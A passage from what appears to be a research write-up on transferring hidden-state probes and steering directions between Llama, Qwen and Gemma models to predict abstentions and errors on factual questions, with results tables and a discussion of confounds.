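| Qwen to Gemma | 0.892 | 0.933 | 91% | 0.65 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.893 | 0.915 | 95% | 0.60 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.928 | 0.945 | 96% | 0.65 |

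Retention is much higher than for sycophancy, even though the models agree only moderately on which questions they can't answer. But in most of the "unknown" cases, the model declined to answer rather than answering incorrectly (82 percent for Llama, 92 percent for Qwen and 68 percent for Gemma).

A probe that perfectly predicted abstentions but couldn't tell wrong answers from right ones would have an AUROC of about 0.91 on Llama. It would correctly rank the 82 percent of "unknown" cases that are abstentions and rank the other 18 percent at chance. The same calculation gives 0.96 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. Predicting abstention alone could therefore account for the Llama and Qwen scores. Gemma's native probe and both probes moved to Gemma scored well above 0.84, so they must also rank many wrong answers above right ones. They may detect coming mistakes, or a slight tendency to abstain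 that is stronger before wrong answers.

Results for wrong answers alone are weaker. Sadeghi and Becker call an error confident if at least four of the five sampled answers repeat it, and uncertain if at most two do. The moved probes flagged uncertain errors 15 to 32 percentage points more often than confident ones, so they are most likely to miss the mistakes that a model makes consistently. Native probes separated the two kinds of error with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.71. A measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible first words separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87.

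The researchers also tried to change the models' behavior by shifting their hidden states along the difference-of-means direction for "unknown". This turned 18 to 44 percent of uncertain errors into abstentions, but only 2 to 5 percent of confident errors. Directions moved from another model had 30 to 79 percent of the native direction's effect on uncertain errors, less than the 89 to 96 percent that the probes retained. A direction that predicts a behavior well in a new model may therefore be much less effective at causing it there.

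The high retention also doesn't establish that the moved probes detect what the new model itself has learned. More than half of the questions ask who directed, wrote or produced a film or other work, and others ask for the capital of a region. The researchers also chose equal numbers of questions from four levels of popularity. A classifier that used only the type of question and the popularity of its subject might predict failure well for all three models, but Sadeghi and Becker don't report one. Testing how well the source model's own probe scores predict the new model's outcomes, as Alpman and Altun did for sycophancy, would show whether access to the new model's hidden states improves the predictions.
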